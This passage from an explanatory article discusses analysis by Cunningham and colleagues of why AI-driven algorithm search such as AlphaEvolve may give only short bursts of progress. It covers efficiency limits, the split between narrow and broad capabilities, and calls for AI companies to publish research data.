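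Their analysis also explains why an evolutionary search might produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training requires two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing by 45%, but even eliminating it would cut the total by only 50%. Some processes also have a limit on how efficient they can become. If code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training faces both limits.

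Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, such as making code run faster. They therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while progress in broad ones does not. This distinction matters for evolving general intelligence because AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and ASI-Evolve all depend on automatic tests. A search could become very good at passing such tests without improving as much at work that is slow or difficult to judge.

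Better data could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.
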